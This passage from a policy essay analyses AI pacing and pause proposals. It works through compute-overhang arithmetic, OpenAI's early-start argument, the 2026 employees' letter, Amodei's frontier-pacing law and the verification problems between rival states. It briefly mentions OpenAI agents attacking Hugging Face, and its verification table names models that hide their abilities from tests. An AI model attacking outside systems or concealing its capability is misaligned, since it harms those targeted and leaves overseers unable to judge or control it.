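These remedies deal better with the elite than with the aggression, because a million amplified people could either restrain each other or fight. But Gannis's contrast between people and machines has also weakened, because today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so aren't free of human baggage either.

IA also uses the same tools as AI. The Anthropic researchers who try ten ideas at once with Claude are amplified people in Vinge's sense, and their work makes AI progress faster. IA would limit the pace only if a company had to keep people involved. If people still did a tenth of the research, the whole process could run at most ten times as fast as before, and tools that tripled their speed would raise that limit to thirty times. But a person who approves work without understanding it doesn't check it and does little to slow the research.

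### How a pause can lead to a jump

A slowdown can also make the later rise in AI capability steeper. Suppose governments forbid any training run larger than today's. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, but nobody may use them to train a bigger model. When the limit ends, a company can use the accumulated chips and methods, known as an overhang, all at once.

Suppose that the compute for the largest training run triples every year and that methods also become three times as efficient, both close to recent rates. The product of the two, which researchers call effective compute, grows ninefold a year. After two years it would normally have grown 81-fold. The effect of a two-year pause depends on what continues during it:

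| What keeps growing during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Delay in reaching the 81-fold level |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 81-fold | None |
| Chips only | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Methods only | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Neither | None | 2 years |

In the first case, the pause gives developers two years to study existing models but doesn't delay the more powerful one. They also never build the ninefold model that would have come in between, so they can't learn from its faults. The jump would be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because training takes months and a company would have trouble managing a run so much larger than any before.

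A government could avoid the jump at the end of a pause by also limiting chip production, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Supporters of a pause therefore blame the jump on a badly managed ending. That is fair, but a pause might well end badly, for instance if one country suspects another of cheating and suddenly abandons it.

### OpenAI's case for starting early

OpenAI cited overhang as a reason to start early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a takeoff that began soon and went slowly. They reasoned that an early start would leave less unused compute and would probably make coordination easier.

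The argument assumes that the supply of chips grows by itself, but AI companies pay for much of that growth. In 2025, OpenAI signed deals for computing power worth up to $1.5 trillion. Starting early can also leave a larger overhang, because companies that haven't yet spent as much as they could on compute can still increase it very quickly.

Even if an early start makes the takeoff slower, a late start might still be safer. Suppose a takeoff that starts now would last four years, and one that starts in ten years would last two. The late start would give people twelve years to prepare instead of four, but they would have human-level systems to study for only two of those years. Which start is safer depends on how much safety research people can do before such systems exist.

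Altman also expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly, so starting early might not leave much time when it matters most. He thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat.

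### The employees' letter

In 2026 many people in the industry decided that such a point was close. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan has the United States and China jointly pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. The reviewer in Semafor's *View* thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside.

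On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. When Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

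They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. This helped them collect signatures, since people who disagreed about the present danger could still want the option to slow down later. It also fits their diagnosis, which accepts most of Vinge's argument but treats his fourth premise as a problem that engineers and diplomats can work on. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed as well.

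The timing also helped, because OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

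### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, according to the Indian Express: independent evaluators inside each company, shared standards and limits on the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

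They didn't say how much slower the pace would be. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of them had named a model that would be delayed. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that pacing meant accepting the burden of extra safety work, not stopping. OpenAI had begun writing an argument that a training run was safe before starting any run likely to make a model much more capable.

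Amodei was more specific on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed a law that would apply only to companies at the frontier and would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
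- Outside evaluators would have access like that of employees, on the model of bank supervision.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Only the fourth part includes a number. If there are six more generations, as Häggström estimates, the waits would add up to about 12 to 18 months, which is longer than most estimates of China's lag. They would set companies back by less than that, because a company could keep using its older models during each wait. But a law that binds only American companies could still use up their lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants export controls alongside it.

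Anthropic also took steps of its own. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others.

The postponement probably delayed dangerous AI very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about ten hours for each week of postponement. The rule about the nearest competitor could explain why the effect is so small. If a rival is three days behind, a six-week delay at Anthropic can't put off dangerous capabilities by more than three days. Anthropic's other research also continued, so the company itself may lose less than six weeks.

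Anthropic may still use the postponement to protect the model from theft and study its faults. But Tech Trenches noted that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, as one of the risks to its business. Anthropic had therefore already decided on the delay, which the essay presented as part of a broader effort.

### Permission to slow down

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told the companies in September to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI *are* the frontier, so they could slow it without a law. He also said caution was good business, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge lawsuits. If the companies demanded their preferred regulations first,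 he would conclude that they were attempting regulatory capture, or using regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

Sacks is right that each company could slow down tomorrow. But neither would know whether the other had slowed too, and a third developer would limit the benefit even if both did. He advised the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, while accusing them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Yet antitrust law may forbid two dominant firms from agreeing on how fast each will move. Altman thought companies could start safety work without an antitrust exemption, but safety work is easier to do alone than a mutual slowdown.

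The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a law requiring audits protects the companies that already lead, because a large company can easily pay for audits and a startup can't. It says lawsuits, which Amodei's September essay hadn't mentioned, would be fairer because their cost grows with the harm a product does.

Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this charge. It leaves companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and it exempts smaller firms. Sacks repeated the charge anyway. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that such rules don't work for "the long tail of small custom models". That would be a strong objection to a law that covered those models, but Amodei's wouldn't cover them. A startup that caught up with the leading companies would still face the full cost, so the law would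 give those companies some protection.

Exempting small developers spares startups the burden of regulation, but it leaves companies behind the leaders free to reach the same capabilities later. Safety advocates also worry that exempt developers could release models that anyone can download and modify.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this reason applies only to a pause that leaves those states out, and he wanted Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano called for a pause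 in November, until alignment and security are in a much better state.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump rejected the idea in September, and Vice President JD Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

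Alberto reports that Xi called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook". Xi was rejecting Amodei's terms, which included restrictions on chips for China, and it is unclear whether Beijing would accept others. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, China's top diplomat said his government was speeding up plans for a global organization for AI cooperation. But such cooperation needn't slow the pace, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

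### What rivals would have to agree on

An agreement on pace would need a limit that the parties can state precisely, check and enforce. Limits on large physical objects are the easiest to state and check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centers, which are hard to hide, as are their power supplies. But such a cap wouldn't limit existing chips or better methods, so it corresponds to the third row of the overhang table, where a two-year pause gains one year.

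Limits on what AI can do address the danger more directly than limits on compute, but they are harder to write down. Amodei prefers them but gave no values. OpenAI proposed a possible scale on the same day. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as the most promising basis for thresholds and will publish its own progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

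A perplexity figure is easy to put in a treaty, but the parties would have to test their models on the same text and make sure nobody had trained on it. Training on particular tasks could also make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can really measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

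| Limit | What outsiders must check | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts of new data centers | Buildings and power supplies | Better methods, more use of existing chips |
| Compute per training run | What the chips are doing | Many smaller runs, better methods |
| Capability | Tests of unreleased models | Hidden models, or models that hide their ability |
| Wait before a model does research | What staff use the model for | Capability work under the name of safety work |

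Checking the last three requires inside access to a company. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees this access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But companies still decide who gets in, and Anthropic redacted the key evidence in METR's report on the company's pace. Mowshowitz says evaluators haven't received everything Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Two rival governments would have far more to protect, so they would need ways to show how they were using their chips without revealing what they had learned.

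Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States should prepare for pacing now without committing to it. They aren't certain that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If automated research passed a danger threshold, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. Their follow-up with several colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, calls for faster work on technology to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

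Verification also gets harder as the takeoff gets faster. If inspectors had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would catch a year-long project 93% of the time, a three-month one 49% of the time, and a two-week one only 11% of the time. If a cheater could reach superintelligence in a few hundred hours, inspections would deter almost nobody. Rivals who want to choose the pace therefore have to agree on it while it is still fairly slow.

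Enforcement is simplest inside one country, where a regulator can block a training run and a court can punish a company that goes ahead. Even there, Mowshowitz fears that companies could satisfy the rules only on paper, since Anthropic already wrote one safety framework for a California law alongside the policy it actually follows. No such court exists between countries. Each side could threaten to resume its own work, cut off the other's chips or, as in the MAIM proposal, sabotage the other's data centers. Chip controls are the main penalty the United States could use, but it already imposes them, so it might have to offer to relax them to give China a reason to sign.
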